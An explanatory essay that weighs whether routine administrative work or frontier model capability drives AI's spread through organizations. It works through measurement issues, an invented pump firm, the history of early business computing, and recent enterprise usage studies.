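# Does routine administrative use or frontier capability drive the spread of AI through organizations?

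## What is being compared, and how adoption is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread quickly through offices, hospitals and public agencies since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Organizations use these models, and older kinds of AI, for much routine work, such as reading invoices, proposing meeting times and sorting incoming letters by subject. Public attention goes mostly to frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, and to feats such as building a working program from a short request.

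One explanation for the spread of AI is that organizations adopt it to handle their paperwork, and another is that they adopt it because the models keep getting better. The disagreement matters to anyone who forecasts AI's economic effects or decides which uses need supervision, and much of it depends on what people count. A researcher who counts firms and a researcher who counts the text that models process can study the same economy and disagree about where AI is being used.

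### From a new model to a changed workplace

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, powerful but gradual in its effects. It adapts an older theory of how innovations spread to distinguish four stages, which are summarized here from Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a newsletter essay that both men reviewed in draft. Invention is a new method, such as a new way of training a model. Innovation is developing a product that applies the method to a real use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to start using that product. Diffusion, in this scheme, covers the changes to work processes, organizational structures, laws and norms that support adoption.

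Diffusion can also mean simply the spread of a technology's use across and within organizations. This sense suits a comparison of the two explanations better because it leaves open whether reorganization or better models drive that spread.

A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, gives an example from law. The next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. One firm's decision to buy it would be adoption.

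Each stage needs its own measure, and people often use the wrong one. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, pairs methods with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), products with uplift studies (how much the product improves people's performance), early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. A model's passing score on the bar exam is therefore evidence about the first stage. It is little evidence of whether the model is useful to lawyers, because their work differs from answering exam questions.

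The stages also affect one another. Developers of self-driving cars needed years of road trials to improve the cars, so use came partly before the invention was finished. A vendor can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, which makes it easy to mistake release for adoption. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the two and measure adoption by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after the release, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety, learning and reorganization limit the speed of adoption, whatever the models can do.

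Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts its users to invent further things with it. The electric dynamo is a standard example. The users' part is called co-invention, the work an organization does to turn a general technology into a working application of its own. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) traces the term to a 1996 study of business computing by Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein. They found that this work was substantial and that tools on the market could not easily reduce it, because it depended on knowledge of the user's own processes and data.

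Castellacci's own case is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In 2025 KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors, and gave it the records of KPMG's past software migrations. KPMG trained no new model and instead put its effort into judging which of three million documents were worth including. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day.

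Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not settle which explanation is right, because the definition includes both continual improvement, which fits the frontier-capability explanation, and users' own adaptation, which fits the routine-use explanation.

### Departments, tasks and capabilities

People discussing "back-office AI" tend to confuse where an organization uses AI, what kind of work the AI does and how advanced the model is. The back office consists of the departments that do not deal with customers, such as finance, personnel, procurement and records. Routine administrative use means using AI to sort, schedule or handle documents, in any department. A frontier capability is something the best current models can do and earlier ones could not, or could do only unreliably.

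An invented firm, Tarrow Pumps, illustrates the different kinds of AI use. It makes industrial pumps and has 400 employees in eight departments. Five people in accounts use software that copies the supplier, date and amount from each scanned invoice into the ledger. Sixty sales staff draft emails with a chatbot. Twelve engineers run coding agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. One assistant in each department uses an AI scheduling tool to book meetings.

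The labels "back office" and "routine" both fit the accounts team's invoice work, but they don't always apply together. A salesperson may use the same chatbot to write an email confirming a delivery date and, within ten minutes, a pitch to a large new customer. The email is routine administrative work, even though sales is not a back-office department. The accounts team also does work that is not routine, such as deciding whether a supplier's claim is fraudulent.

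A routine task does not imply an old or simple model either. If the chatbot's vendor upgrades the default model, Tarrow's delivery confirmations will run on a frontier model, although an older one wrote them perfectly well. An engineer may also use a powerful coding agent to correct the date format in a spreadsheet. Product names are a poor guide too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compare ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, but concede that the line between the two is blurred. In one week of June 2026, 60.3 percent of exchanges in Codex and 21.9 percent of those in ChatGPT involved an outside software tool.

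*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines usage records from firms that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that employers administer centrally. Engineers lean towards debugging and finance staff towards tax, but document writing, communication and technical work turn up in almost every kind of job. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, counts AI use separately at three levels: whether a firm uses AI at all, which business functions use it (such as sales or information technology), and which tasks workers use it for (such as writing or document analysis). These counts can differ because some workers use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms have adopted AI that their workers do not use in their own tasks.

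### Four rankings of one firm

If Tarrow's finance director wants to know the firm's main use of AI, the answer depends on which column is used. The fourth column counts tokens, the units of text in which providers measure model use. A token is about a word or part of one.

| Use in one month | Departments | People | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking meetings | 8 | 8 | 2 million | $240 |
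| Reading invoices | 1 | 5 | 15 million | $9,000 |
| Drafting sales emails | 1 | 60 | 9 million | $1,800 |
| Coding agents | 1 | 12 | 600 million | $3,000 |

Booking meetings ranks first by number of departments, sales email by number of people, coding agents by tokens, and invoice processing by money. The figures are made up, but the differences between the rankings have ordinary causes. A coding agent rereads large files at every step of its work, so one engineer can easily use 50 million tokens a month. The accounts software reads 6,000 invoices at about 2,500 tokens each, or about 15 million tokens in total, and the model itself costs perhaps $300. The remaining $8,700 pays for a software licence and a contractor who keeps the software in step with the ledger, and most of it is spending on co-invention. If the director counted only payments to the companies that run the models, coding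 agents would rank first by money as well.

Both OpenAI studies count output tokens, the text that a model writes, and leave out the text it reads. An invoice takes about 2,200 tokens to read and 300 to write up, while a sales email might take 600 to read and 400 to write. The accounts team uses more total tokens than the sales staff, 15 million against 9 million, but fewer output tokens, 1.8 million against 3.6 million. Counting only output tokens therefore understates the use of AI for work that consists mainly of reading documents, which includes much of routine administration.

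### Breadth, depth and the unit of the count

Breadth is how many firms, departments or workers use AI at all, and depth is how much work each user or firm gives it, measured in hours, messages, tokens or money. At Tarrow, sales staff account for most of the breadth and engineers for most of the depth, with an engineer using over three hundred times as many tokens as a salesperson. Johnston and colleagues found a similar split among OpenAI's business customers, where 17.3 percent of users had used Codex in the previous four weeks but Codex produced 63.3 percent of the output tokens.

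Chatterji and colleagues point out that depth has no single measure. They track messages per employee, weekly users per employee, output tokens per employee and messages per active user, because a firm can score high on one and low on another. An engineer who sends an agent 150 instructions a month and a salesperson who drafts 150 emails have the same message count. The measures also differ by task. In their data, legal questions and financial or tax questions come from many workers each week but account for comparatively few messages. None of these measures captures value, and a few thousand invoices paid on time may be worth more to Tarrow than several hundred million tokens of code.

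Survey researchers mostly measure breadth, and the wording of the question determines which uses they count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes how the bureau changed its regular business survey in November 2025. The survey previously asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. It now asks about use in any business function. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) notes that the old wording also missed firms that used AI to prepare marketing material or organize accounts. The old question would have excluded Tarrow's use of AI for invoices, emails and meetings, but included the engineers' agents if their code went into the pumps. A firm identical to Tarrow but without engineers would have been recorded as using no AI. The old series therefore understated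 the uses that the routine explanation relies on. Such wording has a large effect. Castellacci cites an American study in which 7 percent of firms reported using AI in production and 17 percent in any function.

The unit counted matters as much as the survey's wording. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) compares American surveys from the end of 2025 that give adoption rates from 18 to 78 percent, and attributes most of the spread to differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count. Suppose Tarrow is in a town with nine shops of four employees each, none of which uses AI. Counted by firm, adoption is 10 percent, because one firm in ten uses AI. Weighted by employees, it is 92 percent, because 400 of the town's 436 workers have an employer that uses AI. Counted by workers who use AI themselves, it is 19 percent, because only 85 people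 at Tarrow do. The surveys in Allen's note also differ in whether they ask about all AI or only generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Castellacci proposes counting applications instead of firms, with each application defined as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose. Tarrow would then appear as four entries rather than one "yes", and a researcher could see that it uses the invoice software to cut costs and the sales emails to win and keep customers. Few statistical offices collect data this way, so most of the evidence on AI's spread consists of counts of firms, counts of workers or usage records from a single vendor.

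### The two claims

The routine-use claim is that AI spreads through organizations mainly by taking over sorting, scheduling and document handling, which nearly every department has to do and existing models do well enough. The better-models claim is that AI spreads mainly because each generation of models can do work the previous one could not.

If routine administrative use drives the spread of AI, many departments should use it lightly, and the most common tasks should be mundane. Adoption should grow through the organization's own efforts, such as digitizing records, connecting systems and training staff, and should not jump when a new model appears. Firms with access to the same model should differ widely in what they do with it. Cheaper and older models should still be used for much of the work.

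If frontier capability drives the spread of AI, use should rise soon after major model releases, and at about the same time in firms that adopted AI years apart. Growth should be fastest in tasks where the newest models have just become competent, and customers should pay extra for those models. Depth of use should grow faster than breadth, at least at first, as existing users give the models longer and harder jobs.

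Tarrow shows how one might tell the difference. If a much better model replaced the current one overnight and nothing else in the firm changed, the accounts team would still process 6,000 invoices a month, because the suppliers determine that number, but the engineers might start to delegate whole projects. If the model stayed the same and the firm linked its invoice software to its purchasing records, the accounts team could hand over the matching of invoices to orders, and the engineers would notice nothing. The volume of paperwork limits routine use, and organizational work brings a firm closer to that limit, while coding has no obvious limit.

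Johnston and colleagues reason that if capability alone drove the use of agents, people with the same model would use it in similar ways wherever they worked. Large differences between firms at one moment are evidence against that strict claim, but they are compatible with a weaker and more plausible one, that better models raise use everywhere from very different starting points. Testing the weaker claim requires records that follow the same organizations through several model releases. The word "lead" is also ambiguous, because the most common use of AI in an organization may not be the one that makes its AI use grow. A ranking by people or by tokens can show only which use is largest.

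## The case that routine administrative work leads

People who hold the routine-use view think AI spreads through small jobs that organizations repeat thousands of times, such as sorting letters, booking appointments and copying invoices into a ledger. They think this repetition makes AI cheap to try, easy to judge and simple to extend to more paperwork. They argue that most organizations start with routine work, for reasons that would hold even if models stopped improving. Their argument doesn't require routine work to be AI's most valuable use.

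### Cheap errors and known costs

A mistake in routine work usually does little harm. If software files a complaint about a late delivery under "billing", a clerk moves it. Routine work is also quick to check. A clerk can compare an invoice total with a ledger entry in seconds, while a manager might need an afternoon to judge a market analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference with two legal tasks. Sorting requests by area of law has clear correct answers, but preparing a court filing does not, because competent lawyers disagree about strategy.

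An office that handles thousands of similar items can work out its cost per item and so estimate the saving from AI before it signs a contract. It may not need a new supplier, since the company that sells its accounting software can add AI to a program that staff already use and that already holds the records. Many buyers prefer to get AI from a supplier they already have. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists trust in the vendor first among the qualities executives look for in an AI tool. One head of procurement told the researchers the company would rather wait for its existing outsourcing partner to add AI than switch to an unknown firm.

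How much AI saves on routine paperwork depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. In an invented example, a clerk handles a document by hand for $2.50. AI processes it for $0.10, a clerk's check adds $0.50, and 2 percent of documents still contain an error after the check. If an error costs $20, errors add an average of $0.40 per document. If an error costs $500, as it might in a payment order or a notice with a legal deadline, they add $10.00.

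| Per document | Error costs $20 | Error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling by hand | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| AI processing | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Human check | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Average cost of errors | $0.40 | $10.00 |
| Total with AI | $1.00 | $10.60 |
| Saving from AI | $1.50 | –$8.10 |

The same system saves $1.50 per document in the office where errors are cheap and loses $8.10 in the office where they are expensive. It breaks even when an error costs $95. Halving the error rate to 1 percent would add $0.20 per document to the first office's saving and cut the second office's loss by $5.00, to $3.10. For the second office to break even, the model would have to leave errors in fewer than about one document in 260. An office with cheap errors therefore has little reason to wait for a better model or pay extra for one.

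The example assumes that clerks make no errors. If clerks working by hand make as many errors as the AI system lets through, the error costs cancel out and AI saves $1.90 per document, however expensive an error is. The example also leaves out errors whose costs fall on customers or patients instead of the organization.

It also leaves out fixed costs. At these rates Tarrow Pumps would save $9,000 a month on its 6,000 invoices, but its software licence and contractor cost $8,700, which leaves $300. A firm with ten times as many invoices and the same fixed costs would keep $81,300. Using AI for routine work pays off only at high volume, unless a supplier can spread the cost of fitting the software across many customers.

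### Why consequential uses spread slowly

The argument also holds that other uses of AI spread more slowly than routine work. For an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 applications that predict individuals' behavior to help organizations make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores or predictions of child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. Complex machine learning was rare, and they found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models.

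Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow spread of AI in high-risk work largely to safety, because developers of a complex model cannot easily foresee every condition in which it will run. Their main example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only after someone suspects an infection. Regulators of medical devices and other high-risk products slow such uses further, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion in this kind of work to generally remain slow.

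This is good evidence that consequential uses spread slowly, but not that routine uses spread fast. Narayanan and Kapoor consider booking travel and answering customers much less consequential than driving, but they think mistakes in these tasks are still serious enough that developers cannot simply let AI agents learn by trial and error. How consequential a task is also depends on where it is done. Missorting messages does little harm at a pump maker but may be dangerous in an emergency department.

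### The cost of fitting a technology to an office

An office might want AI for its paperwork because mistakes there do little harm. Co-invention, the work users must do themselves to make a technology useful, helps explain which offices can have it soon. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) provides the main evidence. It examines the move from mainframes, large central computers that did all the processing, to client/server systems, in which desktop machines share the processing with servers over a network. The study followed 12,545 American sites that used mainframes in 1989, close to 60 percent of all such users, until 1994.

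Bresnahan and Greenstein found that sites using their computers for scientific calculation started switching soonest, while sites that built complex systems of their own started late. This contradicted a popular theory at the time, which predicted that sites with the most complicated systems would switch first because they had the most to gain. Among sites with complex applications, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of home-made software lengthened the expected wait by 10 to 15 percent. Among sites with simple applications, it made almost no difference. Bresnahan and Greenstein explain that business systems define jobs, reports and chains of approval, so a new system forces an organization to redesign those too. The cost rises the more complex the application is and the more it differs from what other organizations do.

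By that measure, much routine administration should be easy. Bresnahan and Greenstein describe back-office accounting as organizationally simpler than airline reservations or cash machines. It runs on a regular schedule, tolerates some delay, and has an established market of standard products and consultants. Castellacci extends the reasoning to AI, arguing that adjustment costs rise with an application's novelty, that building in-house takes more supporting skills and equipment than buying, and that savings are easier to demonstrate than higher sales or better research. By this reasoning, the easiest application is a purchased tool that cuts the cost of a standard task.

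Some of the 1996 data also count against the routine-use view and could be used to support the view that engineers will lead the spread of AI. Banks, insurers, and state and local governments, whose staff use computers mainly for administration and transactions, were among the last to start and finish the switch. Chemical companies, oil and gas producers and makers of electrical equipment, where engineers were the main users, were among the first. Sites that ran a larger share of standard business software also tended to start late.

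However, every site in the sample already had a mainframe, so the paper measures how quickly organizations replaced administrative systems and provides little evidence about how quickly they first automated their paperwork. Co-invention theory predicts that an agent that takes over purchasing, and so changes who approves what, will spread much more slowly than a tool that reads invoices into an existing ledger without changing it, even if both count as administrative work.

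### Payroll and the first business computers

The early history of business computing is the usual precedent for the routine-use view. In the 1940s, experimental machines got some publicity as scientific curiosities. Managers began to take a professional interest in 1953, when commercial computers arrived and people talked of "electronics for the office", according to Thomas Haigh's *Chromium Plated Tabulator*. In Britain, the catering company J. Lyons had already built a computer called LEO. From November 1951 it ran a weekly valuation of bakery output, which was the first routine office job on a computer, according to *Who Was First?*, a ferut.ca page on early machines.

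In the United States, General Electric (GE) became the first commercial customer for the UNIVAC I in 1954. Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business* lists payroll, budget analysis and inventory control among the tasks GE meant to automate at its appliance division. Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Computers in science and technology* describes how companies moved payroll, stock control, order processing and invoicing from punched-card machines to computers, while databases and statistical analysis became routine only later. Punched cards had already forced offices to break this work into standard records, so they had done much of the co-invention before computers arrived.

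Payroll helps explain why GE bought a UNIVAC, but it was not the first thing the computer did, so GE is an imperfect precedent. While a large team worked on payroll, a GE employee named Burton Grad spent about six months writing a manufacturing control program for the dishwasher department. Grad's program was running long before the payroll system was complete, according to a passage quoted on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of computing historians. The museum's catalogue entry for *The First Commercial Computer Application at General Electric* (Grad, 2016) describes the program as probably the first commercial one to run on an American corporate computer. GE underestimated how hard it would be to integrate the UNIVAC, and reports of its trouble worried other potential customers. Payroll is repetitive but not simple, because a company must pay thousands of workers correctly under its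 own rules.

Even payroll may have had to wait for better equipment. GE hired Arthur Andersen in 1952 to study using a computer. According to Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park still an IT innovator*, the firm advised GE in June 1953 to install a UNIVAC with a new printer that produced 600 lines a minute. UNIVAC's previous printer was an electric typewriter, which would have been poorly suited to printing a factory's pay records.

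### Where AI projects have paid off

*The GenAI Divide* is the best-known recent evidence for the routine-use view. It argues that companies spend their AI budgets on sales and marketing while the better returns lie in the back office. Press accounts of it are unreliable. In Fortune, Estrada (2025) described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and treated success as rapid revenue growth. In the report itself, Challapally and colleagues list interviews with representatives of 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

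In the paper, a tool built for a particular task counted as successfully implemented if users or executives had noted a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Revenue growth was not required. An appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators.

The headline claim that 95 percent of organizations get zero return from generative AI is based on task-specific tools. Sixty percent of organizations evaluated one, 20 percent ran a pilot and 5 percent reached successful use. The 95 percent therefore includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75 percent. General-purpose chatbots did far better, with 50 percent of organizations piloting one and 40 percent implementing one. The figures also don't show that the return was zero, because a tool that saved each user ten minutes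 a day would count as a failure if nobody had mentioned a marked effect.

The sample cannot support a precise figure. If the 52 organizations are the base, 5 percent is two or three of them. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent, and this sample was not random. Challapally and colleagues also measured returns only six months after the pilot, although they found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation, and they acknowledge that the short period may understate success. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the report presents as part of the remedy. The design does support the finding that in mid-2025 few of these organizations had a task-specific tool that somebody there considered clearly worthwhile.

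The claim about budgets is also rough. Challapally and colleagues asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 among business functions. They report the share for sales and marketing as about 70 percent in one passage and about 50 percent in others. The back-office gains they list are $2 million to $10 million a year from ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, a 30 percent cut in spending on outside creative agencies, and $1 million a year saved on outsourced risk checks. Customer service and creative work are not usually considered back-office functions, so only document processing and risk checks clearly fit the claim.

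The report gives no project costs either, so nobody can calculate a rate of return and compare it with the gains in sales, such as qualifying leads 40 percent faster. The claim that the back office paid best is an impression from interviews. It is plausible where work was outsourced, because a company that cancels a contract knows exactly what it has saved. Savings are harder to see where salaried staff do the work. A procurement executive at a drug company asked how to justify a tool that made the team faster without increasing revenue or cutting measurable costs, while sales teams could point to email response rates. This difficulty weakens the argument that routine work leads because its cost per item is known, and it runs against Castellacci's expectation that savings are the easiest gains to demonstrate.

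The report's findings on which tools survived support the routine-use view more strongly than its financial figures do. The successful tools handled call summaries and routing, document automation for contracts and forms, and code generation for repetitive engineering tasks. Contract review and sorting spending into categories succeeded quickly, while attempts to automate procurement from end to end failed.

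*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford study, examined only deployments that had worked. It covers 51 cases from 41 organizations in seven countries and relies mainly on reports from executives and project leaders. A sample of successes cannot show how often AI projects succeed or prove what separates successful projects from failures, but it does show in detail what a working project involves.

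One of their cases closely resembles the invented invoice example. A logistics company that leases out refrigerated trailers received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone, and employed seven people to process them. Before the AI could work, staff had to reduce a set of 750 overlapping templates, and experts reviewed thousands of outputs and explained each mistake. The system went live in eight weeks with 85 percent accuracy, and two people now do the work that seven did before.

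The company's president told the developers that 80 percent accuracy was "perfect for us" and declined to pay for more. If 85 percent accuracy means that 15 invoices in 100 need correcting, each of the two remaining employees would correct about 30 per working day, which seems manageable. A pharmacy could not accept the same error rate, because 15 percent of its patients would get the wrong prescription.

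The other cases give similar evidence on co-invention. When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest, 77 percent of the answers concerned change management, data quality and process redesign rather than the technology. In 61 percent of the projects, the organization had already failed at least once. Similar projects also took very different amounts of time. A technology company rebuilt its customer support around AI in six months, while a large bank reported needing several years.

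However, they disagree with Challapally and colleagues about returns. Most of their cases measured cost savings, but the highest returns came from companies that used AI to increase revenue. One retailer used AI to personalize its marketing emails and reported 20 percent more purchases in the first month. An insurance services company began drafting contracts in four hours instead of weeks, and won deals it believed it would otherwise have lost.

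Neither study drew a random sample or calculated returns in the same way for every project, so they do not establish which kind of project has the highest return. The routine-use view does not depend on the answer, because a use can spread widely if it is cheap and safe, even if another use pays more. Surveys that record AI use by business function are better evidence of which uses are widespread.

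### Whether routine work needs the best model

Pereira and colleagues also asked whether the choice of model had mattered. In 42 percent of cases, the organization could have swapped one model for another. In 19 percent the choice was critical, and the rest fell in between. The results differed more sharply by type of task. For routine tasks, such as sorting support requests, searching documents and screening job applicants, the model was interchangeable in 71 percent of cases and critical in none. For advanced tasks, such as complex coding and compliance analysis, it was interchangeable in 18 percent and critical in 35 percent. This is the pattern we would expect if the choice of model matters less where errors cost little, and it is the strongest support for the routine-use view in either study. However, the routine category does not match back-office work, because it includes marketing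 content.

Other results in the same study fit the better-models view. More than two-thirds of the organizations that discussed how they chose a model gave capability as the main reason, ahead of cost. Existing suppliers also do not always win, even with standard documents. One retailer in the study rebuilt a specialist vendor's product with Anthropic's model Claude and cancelled the contract. Challapally and colleagues describe a corporate lawyer whose firm spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool but who still preferred ChatGPT for drafting, although the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology.

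The "interchangeable" models that Pereira and colleagues compared were on sale at the same time, so the comparison shows that an organization did not need the best of them, but not that a model from five years earlier would have been enough. In 91 percent of their cases the system handled unstructured material such as scanned forms, call recordings and chat logs, much of which they describe as unusable two years before. One construction services company received its technicians' parts requests on paper forms and in emails and spreadsheets. It found that ordinary text-recognition software could not read them reliably, so it used generative AI to clean up the extracted text before matching it to a catalogue. Filling in a parts order is routine office work, but the company still needed a recent kind of model to automate it.

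## The case that better models lead

People who hold the better-models view can accept that an older model reads invoices well enough. They focus more on work with many steps in a row, such as finding a fault in a program, correcting it, testing the correction and writing up the change. A model may do each step fairly well and still fail at most whole jobs. On this view, a small improvement in the model can let organizations hand over a kind of work they previously could not hand over at all.

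### Why small gains in reliability matter

If an agent must get 20 steps right to finish a job, and it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it finishes 36 percent of its jobs (0.95^20). At 99 percent per step it finishes 82 percent, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 98 percent.

Suppose the job takes a worker eight hours by hand. Briefing the agent and reviewing its work take three hours, and whenever the agent fails, the worker still has to do the whole job by hand.

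| Success per step | Finishes 1-step jobs | Finishes 20-step jobs | Finishes 100-step jobs | Worker's average time on the 20-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 8.1 hours |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 37% | 4.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 3.2 hours |

The agent with 95 percent reliability takes the worker about eight minutes longer than working alone, so there is no reason to use it. The agent with 99 percent reliability saves three and a half hours, and the break-even point is about 95.2 percent. For a one-step task, such as reading the total on an invoice, moving from 95 to 99 percent adds only four correct results per hundred. This would explain why Pereira and colleagues found that model choice was often critical for advanced tasks and never for routine ones.

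Developers seem to make a similar calculation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that 59 percent worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38 percent did so because guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

The arithmetic leaves out the agent's ability to notice and repair its own mistakes. If it catches and fixes half of them, its reliability per step rises from 95 to 97.5 percent, and it finishes 60 percent of the 20-step jobs. If it fixes four in five, it does as well as the 99 percent agent. This helps explain why coding came first. A programmer can write automatic tests that show at once whether a change works, but few tests can show whether a sales strategy is sound. An organization can also raise reliability without a better model, by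 giving the agent better ways to check its work.

Mistakes also tend to cluster in hard jobs. If the agent never errs on the easy half of its jobs and gets 90 percent of steps right on the hard half, it still averages 95 percent per step, but it finishes 56 percent of jobs instead of the 36 percent expected if mistakes were spread evenly. A better model would then help only with the hard half.

With the most reliable models, almost all the time a task still takes is the worker's own. Anthropic has met this limit among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic's staff are not typical office workers,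 but the limit would apply to any firm that must review what its agents do.

### Developers' use after two model releases

Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, worked with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago's business school to try to measure how better models change developers' work. They studied developers at 500 companies that used Cursor's product from July 2025 to March 2026. During that time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, both much better at coding than earlier models. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, summarizes the results for Cursor.

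Average weekly messages per user rose by 44 percent. Low-complexity messages increased by 22 percent and high-complexity messages by 68 percent. If the two groups cover all messages and the number of users stayed constant, complex messages grew from about 48 to 56 percent of the total. Developers first used the better models for more work of the same difficulty, and began giving them harder work only after four to six weeks. Cursor and Sarkar suggest that developers needed time to discover what the models could do, and firms to reorganize their work.

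Use rose in every sector studied, with the largest increases in media and advertising (54 percent), software (47 percent) and finance (45 percent). Among types of task, documentation grew most, by 62 percent, followed by architecture (the overall design of a program) at 52 percent and code review at 51 percent. Work on the look of user interfaces grew by only 15 percent. Melas-Kyriazi attributes this to AI writing more code, which leaves more to describe, understand and check. If so, better models also created some of the demand for documentation.

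The delay before developers took on harder work is consistent with the view that better models lead, but the study cannot separate model quality from other causes. Cursor reports no comparison with developers who kept the old models. Over the eight months, developers also gained experience, and Cursor could have changed its product. The effects of the two releases are also hard to distinguish because the releases came within weeks of each other at the end of 2025, according to LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026).

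Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study, roughly February and March 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, so developers had another model to try by then. Message counts are also an uncertain measure of work, because a better model may need fewer messages to finish the same job or may encourage developers to send more.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports a controlled experiment in which 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts (instructions to a model) for two tasks. In a task with a clear goal and fixed criteria, about half of the gain from a model upgrade came from the way people changed their prompts. The importance of this adaptation depended on the kind of task, so the figure does not carry over to coding. But the experiment shows that an upgrade can improve results partly because people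 learn to use it, which would also produce a delay like the one Cursor saw.

Greater use of AI in coding has not yet led to a matching increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains in writing code shrank by the time software was released because people had to do other parts of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, if AI became 10 percent cheaper relative to people, firms would use only about 2.5 percent more AI for each hour of human work. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use. These findings do not refute the claim that better models lead, which concerns how much organizations use AI, but they suggest that human work will limit how far better models alone can increase that use.

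### Agents in OpenAI's enterprise records

OpenAI has records from many more kinds of company than Cursor does. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex produced 64 percent of enterprise customers' output tokens in June 2026, about the same share as in the study by Johnston and colleagues. A companion statement, OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), explains that this share depends on both how often customers use Codex and how much text each task produces. If a typical Codex task produced 20 times as much text as a typical ChatGPT task, Codex could account for 64 percent of tokens with only 8 percent of tasks.

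Each month, OpenAI also ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10 percent with typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. It calls the top group "frontier firms" because of how much they use AI, not which models they have. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. The June gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

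OpenAI points out that heavy-using and typical firms have access to the same models, but better models could still widen the gap between them if only some firms are ready to give an agent long jobs. Consistent with this, 21 percent of weekly active users at heavy-using firms used plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9 percent at typical firms. Connecting agents in this way is much like co-invention. However, people who use a product heavily tend to use more of its features, so plugin use may be a result of heavy use rather than a cause.

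The gap also doesn't show for certain how individual firms changed. OpenAI ranks firms again each month, so a firm with one enormous coding project in June may be in the top group that month but not in July. A few firms with very large projects can raise the ratio while most heavy users change little.

Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, but only 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI gives no starting numbers, so these rates don't show which departments added the most users. If a group of firms began with 10 lawyers and 10,000 engineers on Codex, growth at these rates would add 1,070 lawyers and 40,000 engineers.

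Writing is still the most common use of ChatGPT, but nearly three-quarters of messages to agents concern coding or operating computer systems and other agents. Even in design departments, almost 60 percent of agent messages concern coding. Agents have therefore spread beyond engineers largely by bringing technical work into other departments, while most ordinary writing has stayed with the chatbot. This supports the view that better models drive how deeply organizations use AI, though there is still a good case that routine use drives how widely it spreads.

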